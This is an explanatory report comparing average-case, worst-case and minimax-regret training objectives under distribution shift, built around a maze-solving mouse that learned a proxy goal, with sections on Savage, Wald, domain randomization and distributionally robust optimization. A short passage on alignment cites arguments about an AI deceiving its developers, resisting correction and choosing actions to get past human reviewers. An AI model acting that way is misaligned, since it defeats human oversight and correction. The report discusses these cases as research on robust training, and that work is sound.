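# Average-case, worst-case and minimax-regret objectives for agents under distribution shift

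## Three ways to score a policy when conditions may change

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Training can seldom cover every situation the agent will meet later, so developers need a rule for deciding which of the many behaviors it could learn is best. The standard rule picks the behavior that earns the most on average over the training situations. Decision theory offers two alternatives. One ranks behaviors by the lowest reward they earn in any situation that might arise. The other ranks them by the largest gap, in any such situation, between the reward they earn and the most that any behavior could have earned there. Developers face the same choice in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples to predict labels or numbers, but they measure prediction error instead of reward.

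### The mouse and the cheese

An experiment shows why the choice matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the network still navigated the mazes competently, but it steered the mouse to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. Going to the corner was a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior afterwards. The failure can be partial. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the same work that was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 area, and reports that in unfamiliar mazes the mouse sometimes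 went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

A *level* is one fully specified situation, here a maze with the walls, the mouse's starting square and the cheese all fixed. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and its *return* in a level is the total reward it collects there. Most work counts later rewards slightly less, so that a quick route to the cheese scores higher than a slow one, but the examples below do not. Because a policy or a maze may involve chance, we use the expected return, which is the average over many attempts at the same level.

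The *training distribution* is how often each level occurs in training, and the *deployment distribution* is how often it occurs in use. Any difference between them is a *distribution shift*. For example, the distribution shifts if the cheese is in the corner in 99 out of 100 training mazes but only 1 out of 10 deployment mazes, even though every kind of maze in deployment also occurred in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of shift. Levels with the cheese in the corner make up most of training, and levels where the cheese is elsewhere make up most of deployment.

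### The three objectives

Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ, and Λ for the training distribution. The *average-case objective* is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

Under the average-case objective, the best policy is the one with the highest average return over levels drawn from Λ. Developers often make Λ broad and draw levels from it at random, a technique called domain randomization. The supervised-learning version is empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples.

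The *worst-case objective* has no probabilities in it. In their place it needs an *uncertainty set* U, the collection of levels against which the developer wants protection:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\theta\in U} V(\pi;\theta)$$

The worst-case rule scores each policy by its worst-case value, the lowest return it gets on any level in U, and picks the policy with the highest score. U may also be a set of distributions over levels, in which case the rule is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). If U contains every possible distribution over the levels, DRO is equivalent to the rule over individual levels, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst level. If U contains only distributions fairly close to the training distribution, DRO is less pessimistic.

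*Regret* is what a policy leaves on the table in a given level, the return of the best policy for that level minus its own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The *minimax-regret objective* chooses the policy whose largest regret over U is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\theta\in U} G(\pi;\theta)$$

The benchmark π′ can be a different policy in every level, so the comparison is with an agent that knew in advance which maze it would face. None of the three objectives originated in machine learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) matches uniform domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, worst-case training to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and its own method to Leonard Savage's minimax regret.

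Subtracting the benchmark changes how policies rank only when the objective takes the maximum over levels. Average regret over a fixed distribution ranks policies as average return does, because the average of the best attainable returns is the same for every policy. Even with the maximum, the worst-case and minimax-regret objectives can disagree only if the best attainable return differs between levels in U. Savage (1972) recounts that he had credited the regret idea to Wald, because the two rules coincide in the problems Wald took as typical, until Wald disowned it.

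In supervised learning, even the best possible model has a higher error on noisier distributions. Suppose a model must predict the result of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.25. A worst-case objective counts all of the model's loss, while regret subtracts the 0.25 that no model could avoid. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) compare the two objectives over reweighted versions of the training distribution in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They argue that regret is the fairer quantity to compare across distributions with unequal noise.

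### Other uses of the word

"Regret" has a different meaning in online learning, where a learner makes a long series of decisions and gets feedback after each. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) defines it in the usual way, as the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss that the best single fixed decision, chosen in hindsight, would have had over the same rounds.

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_t) \;-\; \min_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi)$$

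Dynamic regret, a stricter variant, compares the learner with the best decision for each round separately. When the learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions of unknown value, the benchmark is always taking the best action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the natural aim in this setting as regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

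Cumulative regret is a sum over time, and it describes a learning procedure. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi notes in his foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), it measures an algorithm running on a sequence of data, whereas statistical learning measures a fixed predictor after training. Cumulative regret can be high when the final policy's regret is zero, and the reverse is also possible. A mouse that wanders around one maze for a thousand rounds before settling on the shortest route has high cumulative regret, but its final policy has zero regret in that maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no cumulative regret over a long series of mazes with the cheese in the corner, but it has the maximum possible regret in a maze with the cheese elsewhere. The two notions are easy to confuse because some algorithms involve both. Agarwal and Zhang, for example, compute their minimax-regret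 model by setting up a game between two players, one of them a "no-regret" online learner.

Nor does regret here mean a feeling. Economists have, since the early 1980s, modelled people who foresee remorse and choose so as to avoid it. The regret in this report is arithmetic on returns, and a thermostat has it whenever another setting would have done better. (Savage's own word for the quantity was "loss", which machine learning now uses for prediction error.)

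### One table, three winners

Suppose there are only three mazes, and reaching the cheese is worth 1. The common maze makes up 90% of training and has the cheese in the corner. The rare maze makes up 9% and has the cheese somewhere else. The last maze makes up 1% and has the cheese in the corner, but the only route to it runs through a door that opens one time in ten, so the best possible expected return is 0.1. Training might produce any of three policies. The corner-runner heads for the corner whatever it sees. The all-rounder looks for the cheese and reaches it nine times out of ten, but turns back at the door. The cautious policy has learned to wait at doors and is poor at everything else. The numbers are invented, and bold marks the best score in each of the last three columns.

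| Policy | Common (90%) | Rare (9%) | Nearly hopeless (1%) | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-runner | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.901** | 0 | 1.0 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 | **0.1** |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.298 | **0.1** | 0.7 |
| *Best attainable* | *1.0* | *1.0* | *0.1* | | | |

The corner-runner has the highest average score, 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.901. The cautious policy has the highest worst-case score, because it never scores below 0.1 and the other two each score zero in some maze. The all-rounder has the lowest maximum regret, because it is never more than 0.1 short of the best possible score, while the cautious policy falls 0.7 short in the two ordinary mazes and the corner-runner gets none of the available reward in the rare one.

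The right choice depends on deployment conditions. If deployment looks like training, the corner-runner has the highest average of the three, by a hundredth. If the frequencies of the common and rare mazes are swapped, so that the cheese is away from the corner 90% of the time, the corner-runner's average drops to 0.091 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.891.

Small changes to the mix of mazes can also change which policy wins. If the rare maze's share rises above 10% at the common maze's expense, the all-rounder overtakes the corner-runner on average return. If the nearly hopeless maze, which makes up one training level in a hundred, is removed, the worst returns become 0, 0.9 and 0.3, and the all-rounder wins on the worst-case objective too. The worst-case and minimax-regret objectives favored different policies only because of that maze.

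### Why near-optimal is the case that matters

One policy is missing from the table: the ideal mouse, which earns 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. It would average 0.991, have no regret anywhere and tie with the cautious policy on the worst case. If training reliably found it, the choice of objective would hardly matter. (This assumes that the mouse can tell the mazes apart. Where two mazes look alike and call for different moves, no single policy is best in both.)

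Training does not reliably find the optimal policy. Developers stop when the budget runs out or the score stops rising, short of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore treat the outcome of training as an arbitrary policy whose score is within a small tolerance ε of the best possible score. Under the average-case objective, failing in one kind of level lowers the score by the regret there multiplied by how often the level occurs. For the corner-runner, that is a noticeable 1.0 × 0.09 = 0.09. If the cheese had been outside the corner in only one training maze in a thousand, the reduction would have been 0.001, and in one in a hundred thousand, 0.00001. Once the reduction is below ε, a mouse that never looks for the cheese counts as a success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this in a theorem.

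The argument shows that the objective permits the corner-runner, but whether training produces it depends on what the network learns easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or occurs more often along the way. "Go to the corner" seems likely to be such a proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 environments in parallel in each training cycle. If each environment holds one maze, and one maze in ten thousand has the cheese away from the corner, then only about one cycle in forty includes such a maze. In the other cycles, nothing in training discourages the policy from always going to the corner.

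If tolerance is the problem, longer training should help, and it does to some extent. In one of their environments, the maze contains a dish as well as the cheese, usually on the same square. When the two were apart in 0.1% of training mazes, policies trained with domain randomization gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. When the two were apart less often, those policies still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million. These results are averages over three training runs in one small environment, but they are consistent with the argument.

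Under minimax regret, by contrast, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of zero falls short of the best possible return by at most ε in every level, however rare. The corner-runner's largest regret stays at 1.0 whether the rare maze makes up 9% of training or a millionth of it, provided that the training process finds that maze.

The worst-case objective works poorly here. In the table, the best possible worst return is 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.1 accepts every policy, including one that never moves. If the last maze were impossible, every policy would be optimal under this objective. Unsolvable mazes also occur in experiments. About 18% of the corner mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated were unsolvable because a wall separated the mouse from the cheese. When they trained on the mazes where the current policy had its lowest return, unsolvable mazes grew to around 80% of the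 training pool in most settings, and the resulting policies did poorly even in ordinary mazes. They suspect this is because a mouse that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about what a developer can know. The average-case objective is hard to fault when the training frequencies are a decent forecast of use. When they aren't, a defender can recommend broadening them and training for longer, though how well that works is an empirical question. The robust objectives don't need the frequencies, but somebody has to choose the uncertainty set, and a single entry can matter a great deal, as the door in the table shows. Minimax regret also requires the best attainable return in each level. This can be calculated exactly for a small maze, but for most tasks it is unknown, and the training process has to estimate it while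 also searching for levels where regret is high.

It is also unclear that shortfall is always the right thing to even out. Agarwal and Zhang, who favor regret, give an example against their own view. One model has an error of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second, while another has slightly over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Almost anyone would choose the second model, and so does DRO. Minimax regret selects the first because a third model has zero error on the first distribution, which makes the second model's largest regret slightly higher than the first model's.

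The all-rounder gives up a tenth of its return in nine mazes out of ten to guard against a maze it may never meet. Experiments are needed to determine whether real systems give up more or less than that, and whether the objective makes any difference to a very large network, which may fit every training case perfectly however those cases are weighted. Everything above also assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward is itself an estimate, a search for levels with high regret may turn up levels where the estimate is wrong.

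## The case for optimizing the average

A developer who optimizes an average must choose what to average over. The corner-running mouse learned from mazes that always had the cheese in one place, and the simplest remedy is to keep the same objective but train on more varied mazes. This approach has a long record of practical success in robotics. An older theoretical argument for it also bears on whether the robust objectives are real alternatives to averaging.

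### Savage's argument

Savage gave minimax regret its classic treatment, but he did not think it was the right way to choose. His *The Foundations of Statistics* sets out seven postulates for consistent choice. A person who obeys them acts as though she had assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a utility (a number for how good it is) to every outcome, and then chosen the action with the highest expected utility. The postulates are mostly about preferences, and the probabilities are derived from them.

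The first postulate requires that a person can rank any two actions and that the rankings are never circular. Much of the argument depends on the second, which formalizes what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He introduces it with the example of a businessman considering buying property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Formally, if two actions have the same consequences in some states of the world, those states should not affect the choice between them.

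An average obeys this rule because the shared states add the same amount to both policies' averages. The worst-case objective breaks it. In the three-policy table, the corner-runner and the cautious policy both get 0.1 in the nearly hopeless maze, and the worst-case objective prefers the cautious policy because its lowest score is 0.1 and the corner-runner's is 0. If the door in the nearly hopeless maze never opened, both would get 0 there. The difference between their scores in each maze would not change, but the worst-case objective would rank them equal.

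Minimax regret has a different problem, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff: its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Savage compares this to a shopper who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have duck instead of chicken. Suppose a fourth policy is found that can force the door, earning 1.0 in the nearly hopeless maze and nothing in the other two. The best attainable return in that maze rises from 0.1 to 1.0, so the all-rounder, which turns back at the door, now has a largest regret of 1.0. The cautious policy's largest regret is 0.9, the smallest of the four. Minimax regret therefore switches from the all-rounder to the cautious policy, even though it doesn't choose the new policy.

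Savage did not think the objection was fatal. He regarded minimax as a rule of thumb for cases where a person's probabilities are too vague to use, and he knew of nobody who claimed that it picked the best action. But in his 1971 preface to the later edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

This argument applies only to those who accept the postulates, which are demanding. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that anyone who accepts them must treat all uncertainty as ordinary probability, so that a president's re-election is handled the same way as a fair coin toss. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, calls an expected-utility analysis an argument by analogy between the problem at hand and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is close for a mouse whose developer draws mazes at random, but looser for deployment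 in conditions that nobody has sampled.

### Every undominated policy is best on some average

Abraham Wald gave another argument for averaging that does not need the sure-thing principle. It starts from the weaker requirement that we never choose a policy if another does at least as well in every level and better in at least one. Statisticians say that the better policy *dominates* the other, and they call a policy *admissible* if nothing dominates it.

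Wald's *complete class theorem* shows that, under standard conditions, every admissible policy either has the best average performance for some *prior* or is a limit of such policies. A prior is a probability distribution over situations that the chooser adopts in advance. *Statistical decision theory* (Kasy, 2026) gives a simple version of the theorem with three conditions. The set of situations must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), performance must vary continuously across it, and the chooser must be able to randomize between policies. With a finite list of mazes, the first two conditions hold automatically.

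The proof for a finite list is geometric, and the essay *Complete Class* sets it out. Give each policy a point whose coordinates are its returns in the different mazes. Flipping a weighted coin between two policies gives every point on the line between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. Now take an admissible policy π*. The points that would improve on it form a second convex region, and the two regions do not overlap. A flat surface therefore separates them. The direction perpendicular to that surface has no negative components, and rescaling it to sum to 1 turns it into a set of probabilities w with

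$$\sum_{\theta} w_\theta\, V(\pi^*;\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta} w_\theta\, V(\pi;\theta) \quad \text{for every achievable } \pi$$

Kasy finds this more convincing than an argument from axioms, because admissibility is a very sensible requirement, while the axiom corresponding to the sure-thing principle is more debatable. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior.

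If the three policies in the table are the only ones training can produce, all of them are admissible, so each should have the best average under some prior. The all-rounder needs the rare maze to have a share of more than 10% to beat the corner-runner, and the nearly hopeless maze to have a probability below 6/7 to beat the cautious policy. A prior that gives each maze a probability of one third satisfies both conditions.

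| Prior (common / rare / nearly hopeless) | Corner-runner | All-rounder | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | **0.901** | 0.891 | 0.298 |
| One third each | 0.367 | **0.600** | 0.233 |
| 1% / 9% / 90% | 0.100 | 0.090 | **0.120** |

A developer who wants the all-rounder can therefore keep the average-case objective and change the mix of mazes.

The minimax rules correspond to *least favorable priors*, the priors under which the best policy's average loss is as high as possible. Hult's lecture notes on decision theory state that if a rule is average-optimal under a prior, and its expected loss in every situation is no higher than its average loss under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable. The all-rounder meets these conditions with regret as the loss, because its regret is 0.1 in every maze. For worst-case return, the least favorable prior in this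 example puts all its weight on the nearly hopeless maze. This makes the worst-case objective look hard to defend, since optimizing it means planning as if the mouse will always meet the door.

The restriction to admissible policies matters. Suppose there are two situations, and one specialist earns 10 and 1 in them, another earns 1 and 10, and a generalist earns 2 in both. No prior makes the generalist the best choice. *Complete Class* explains that tossing a coin to choose between the specialists earns 5.5 on average in each situation, so the generalist is dominated. The all-rounder is not dominated in this way, because no mixture of the other two policies earns more than 0.3 in the rare maze.

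### Domain randomization

In practice, developers usually broaden the average through domain randomization. They start with a simulator and list the features that might differ in use. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) sorts these into visual features, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, and physical ones, such as mass, friction and contact forces. The developers then choose a range for each feature, often around the best estimate of its value. At the start of each training attempt, the simulator draws a value for every feature, usually uniformly and independently. The agent acts in the resulting world, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over a large batch of attempts. After many rounds, the developers deploy the policy in the real world, often with no further training.

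Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. *CAD2RL* (2016) had already reported a policy for collision-free indoor flight trained only on heavily randomized renderings.

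The clearest early evidence came from a robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) compared five policies, each trained with a different set of randomizations, by how many rotations of an object the physical hand completed in a row. The median was 13 with all randomizations, 2 without randomized physics and 0 without any. The researchers alternated between policies in case the robot's condition changed, though the policy with no randomizations got only ten trials. Robustness took a lot of training time, most of it spent learning to cope with varied physics.

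More recent work shows the same pattern. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Models trained on clean simulations did poorly on real robots, while those trained with varied background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together did best. Changing the background or camera position at every frame, instead of once per attempt, raised real-world success by a further 3–8%. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and mechanical errors with temporary service errors.

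These successes show that optimizing a broad average works better than optimizing a narrow one, but not that it works better than optimizing a robust objective over the same ranges.

### Why developers like it

The average is also convenient to optimize. The mean return over a random batch of levels is an unbiased estimate of the objective, and the objective stays fixed while the policy learns. Robust training usually adds a second process that searches for bad levels or increases their weight. Changes to the policy then shift this process's objective, and vice versa, and the developer has to build and tune the second process as well.

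Averaging still requires someone to choose the training ranges, though its defenders sometimes say it needs no uncertainty set. But mistakes in those ranges usually do less harm than under a worst-case objective. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a maze that makes up 1% of training can contribute at most 0.01 to any policy's average, whereas the nearly hopeless maze alone determined which policy had the best worst-case return.

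Theorists can compare the approaches precisely in linear quadratic control, where a system responds linearly to its controls and costs are quadratic. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studies a controller designed from limited data about an unknown system. With a well-chosen sampling distribution, domain randomization reaches the best possible rate of improvement as data accumulate. The bound proved for robust control is weaker in the long run, and robust control is computationally harder to extend to nonlinear systems. However, robust control can stabilize the system from a coarser estimate, so it needs less data to get started, which is an argument for caution when a developer knows very little. The theory also has gaps. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of on the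 loss from simulation to reality assume a finite set of actions, while most robots have a continuous one.

### Nobody knows the right prior

Critics reply that the developer has no idea how often each situation will occur. One answer is that using a minimax rule commits her to a prior anyway, and possibly a strange one. Savage discusses estimating a coin's chance of heads from a very long run of tosses, scored by squared error. A perfect estimate has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same. The obvious estimate is the share of heads, and the minimax estimate shifts that share slightly toward one half. The minimax estimate is better by 0.64% if the coin is exactly fair, but the obvious estimate is better by 3.5% if the true chance is 0.6, and by more as the coin gets more lopsided. Savage calculates that anyone who gives less than 84% probability to the chance lying between 0.4 and 0.6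 should prefer the obvious estimate.

This answer is only partly satisfying because, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists, finding one for the all-rounder above required knowing how all three policies perform in every maze. Drawing all situations equally often doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the developer divides them up. If she splits the common maze into nine kinds by wall color and gives all eleven kinds equal weight, the rare maze's share falls from a third to an eleventh, just under 10%, and the corner-runner again has the highest average.

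The other objection is that rare levels provide almost no training signal. This one is easier to answer, because the training mix in a simulator doesn't have to match the mix expected in deployment. If each of the three mazes makes up a third of training, ignoring the rare maze lowers a policy's average return by 0.33 instead of 0.09. The developer does need to oversample the rare maze by a good margin. The all-rounder's lead over the corner-runner is the rare maze's share minus 0.1, so at a share of 11% the lead is only 0.01, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum could end with either policy. At 50% the lead is 0.4.

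Oversampling works only for features someone thought to vary. The corner-runner would probably never have appeared if the developers had randomized the cheese's position, but they would have had to suspect that position mattered. Adaptive versions of domain randomization widen the ranges as the agent improves, or adjust them using real-world data, but *Physical AI* (2026) observes that they adapt only the parameters the developer selected. Combinations are also a problem, because if three independent features each have a troublesome value one time in ten, all three values occur together in only one level in a thousand.

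## The case for guarding against the worst distribution

A developer can often justify a range of maze mixes even when she can't justify a single one. Suppose she expects the nearly hopeless maze to stay at 1% in deployment, and the rare maze, with the cheese away from the corner, to make up between 5% and 50%. The corner-runner then averages 0.941 at the low end of the range and 0.491 at the high end, while the all-rounder averages 0.891 throughout. If she ranks policies by their lowest average in the range, the all-rounder wins, and she doesn't have to decide which share is most likely.

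This rule becomes the average-case objective when the range contains only one mix, and Wald's maximin when it includes every possible mix.

### Beliefs as a set of probabilities

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this compromise an axiomatic basis in 1989, under the name *maxmin expected utility*. They weakened the axiom that plays the part of Savage's sure-thing principle, and added one under which people like to hedge between options they rank equally. Anyone who obeys their axioms acts as though she had a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over states of the world, and ranks each action a by

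$$\min_{p\in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[u(a(s))\big]$$

The standard motivation is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) retells it. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because preferring the first urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the second urn, and preferring it for blue implies the same about blue, but the two chances must add up to 1. A set of priors can explain the preference. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either color there has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4. Half a bet on each color in that urn pays 0.5 for certain,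 so such a person likes to hedge.

Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of the same attitude in financial markets, in insurance and in rhesus macaques choosing between juice rewards. This shows that the attitude is common, but someone who accepts the sure-thing principle can still call it a mistake.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning on the same rule, starting in 2020. Their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, is meant for worlds too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might require every second observation to be a 0 and leave the others open. This amounts to the set of all distributions that satisfy that requirement, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case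 expected utility over the set. Updating is difficult because an agent that simply conditions every distribution on what it has seen may abandon its earlier plan. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching a scaling factor and a constant to each distribution, which keep track of the utility at stake in observations that did not occur.

### Failures too costly to average away

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a different argument for worst-case guarantees in 2018. A powerful system that fails badly even once might do irreversible damage, so good average performance on the training distribution is not enough.

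An average-case objective can account for the severity of a catastrophe, since a developer can assign it a loss of a million, but the training sample may not include one. If a system fails disastrously on one input in a million and she trains it on 100,000 inputs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them triggers the failure. In that case, the loss she assigned to the failure has no effect on the training average.

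Christiano also asks for less than the worst-case objective does. He is mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities for bad ends. A mouse that cannot get through a door has failed harmlessly, so the nearly hopeless maze would not affect his choice of policy. His later essay *My research methodology* describes a search for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI deceiving its developers and resisting correction. He concedes that this is a much higher bar than requiring a method to work if neural networks turn out to learn in convenient ways.

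Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. One applies when an opponent is looking for weak points, as when a misaligned AI chooses its actions to get past human reviewers. Even rare bad actions matter then, because the opponent will find them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, is not an opponent in this sense. If half the policies it might produce were aligned, Shlegeris reasons, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half. Another reason comes from cryptography, where cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message because a method that works under this assumption also works in every easier case.

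Machine learning researchers usually consider a worst-case distribution to get a guarantee, not because they think an adversary chooses, for example, which mazes an agent will face. If a policy averages at least 0.8 under the worst distribution in a set, it also averages at least 0.8 under the true distribution, provided that the true one is in the set.

### Distributionally robust optimization

In supervised learning, write ℓ(f; z) for the loss of model f on example z. Distributionally robust optimization solves

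$$\min_{f}\; \max_{Q\in U}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(f;z)\big]$$

where U is a set of distributions. For an agent, the policy's return takes the place of the loss and the two operations swap. There are two problems here, one inside the other. The inner problem, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem, holds the model fixed and finds the distribution in U on which it does worst. The outer problem changes the model to improve that worst result.

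Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a seller should order when she knows only the mean and variance of demand. His set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets include some strange ones, many of which a developer with plenty of data can safely rule out. Later work therefore usually starts from the training distribution Λ and allows only certain departures from it.

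### Divergence balls

A divergence measures how far a distribution Q has moved from Λ by looking at the ratio of the two frequencies for each example:

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,\Lambda) = \sum_z \Lambda(z)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{\Lambda(z)}\right)$$

The function φ is zero when the ratio is 1. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the two prominent choices, φ(t) = t log t for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence. A divergence ball is the set of distributions whose divergence from Λ is at most a radius ρ.

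For the chi-squared ball, the inner problem has a simple answer. Moving from Λ to Q changes a policy's average return by the sum, over levels, of Λ(θ) times (Q(θ)/Λ(θ) − 1) times the gap between the return in that level and the average return. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of that sum to √ρ times the standard deviation of the returns. As long as no level's weight has to go below zero, some distribution in the ball reaches this limit, and so

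$$\min_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|\Lambda)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big] - \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V(\pi;\theta)\big]}$$

Optimizing for the worst distribution in the ball therefore penalizes uneven returns. Across training mazes, the standard deviation of returns is 0.297 for the corner-runner and 0.090 for the all-rounder. With ρ = 0.01, the corner-runner's worst-case average return is 0.871 and the all-rounder's is 0.882. The distribution that hurts the corner-runner most only raises the rare maze's share from 9% to 11.7%.

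Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) observe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a ball with a large radius can produce overly pessimistic models, because they prepare for implausible distributions. A ball with a small radius does little more than regularize, gently discouraging the model from fitting quirks of the training data.

Every distribution in a KL ball around Λ gives zero probability to any level that Λ does, so increasing the radius doesn't help with levels that never occur in training. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a well-known shortcoming. It also applies to Christiano's one-in-a-million failure when the training sample misses it, because reweighting the sample can't add a missing example.

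### Capped reweighting and CVaR

A cap is easier to interpret than a radius. The developer allows any distribution Q that makes each example at most k times as frequent as in training. The worst such Q puts as much weight as the cap permits on the examples with the highest loss, then on the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. The expected loss under this Q is the average loss on the worst 1/k of the training distribution, which is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. With k = 10, it is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases.

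Applied to the three-policy table, the cap gives these worst-case average returns, with the best in each row in bold:

| Cap k | Corner-runner | All-rounder | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reweighting) | **0.901** | 0.891 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.802 | **0.882** | 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.010 | **0.810** | 0.280 |
| 50 | 0 | **0.450** | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | **0.100** |

The corner-runner wins only when k is below about 1.1, the all-rounder wins from there up to about 86, and the cautious policy wins above that. At k = 10, the rare and nearly hopeless mazes can together fill the whole distribution, which leaves the corner-runner with almost nothing. At k = 100, the nearly hopeless maze can fill it alone, and the rule gives the same answer as Wald's. In this example the developer can be badly wrong about the right cap and still get the all-rounder, but the margin may be narrower in other cases.

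Sorting every example by loss at every training step would be expensive, but there is a shortcut. Take any threshold c and any Q that respects the cap. Then

$$\sum_z Q(z)\,\ell(z) = c + \sum_z Q(z)\big(\ell(z)-c\big) \le c + \sum_z Q(z)\max\big(\ell(z)-c,\,0\big) \le c + k\sum_z \Lambda(z)\max\big(\ell(z)-c,\,0\big)$$

The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second uses the cap. Every c therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For one c the bound is exact. Choose c as the loss at which the worst 1/k of the training distribution begins, and let Q give the full k times the training weight to every example above c, nothing to those below, and whatever is left over to those exactly at c. Both inequalities then become equalities, which proves that

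$$\max_{Q\le k\Lambda}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(f;z)\big] = \min_c \Big\{ c + k\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Lambda}\big[\max(\ell(f;z)-c,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The loss in each maze is 1 minus the return. The corner-runner has zero loss in more than half of the training mazes, so c = 0 when k = 2, and the formula gives 2 × (0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.198. This matches the return of 0.802 in the table.

The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search for one extra number, c. A developer can adjust the model and c together by gradient descent on ordinary training samples, and only examples with a loss above c influence the model.

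The shortcut is biased when she can observe a level's loss only through noisy attempts. Suppose a level's true expected loss is exactly c, and single attempts come out 0.1 above or below it equally often. The true value of max(loss − c, 0) is 0, but its average over single attempts is 0.05, because attempts above c count as 0.1 and attempts below it count as 0. Sagawa and colleagues give this kind of bias as the reason the method fails when the units are groups of examples rather than single examples. The same bias arises in a maze with a door that opens one time in ten.

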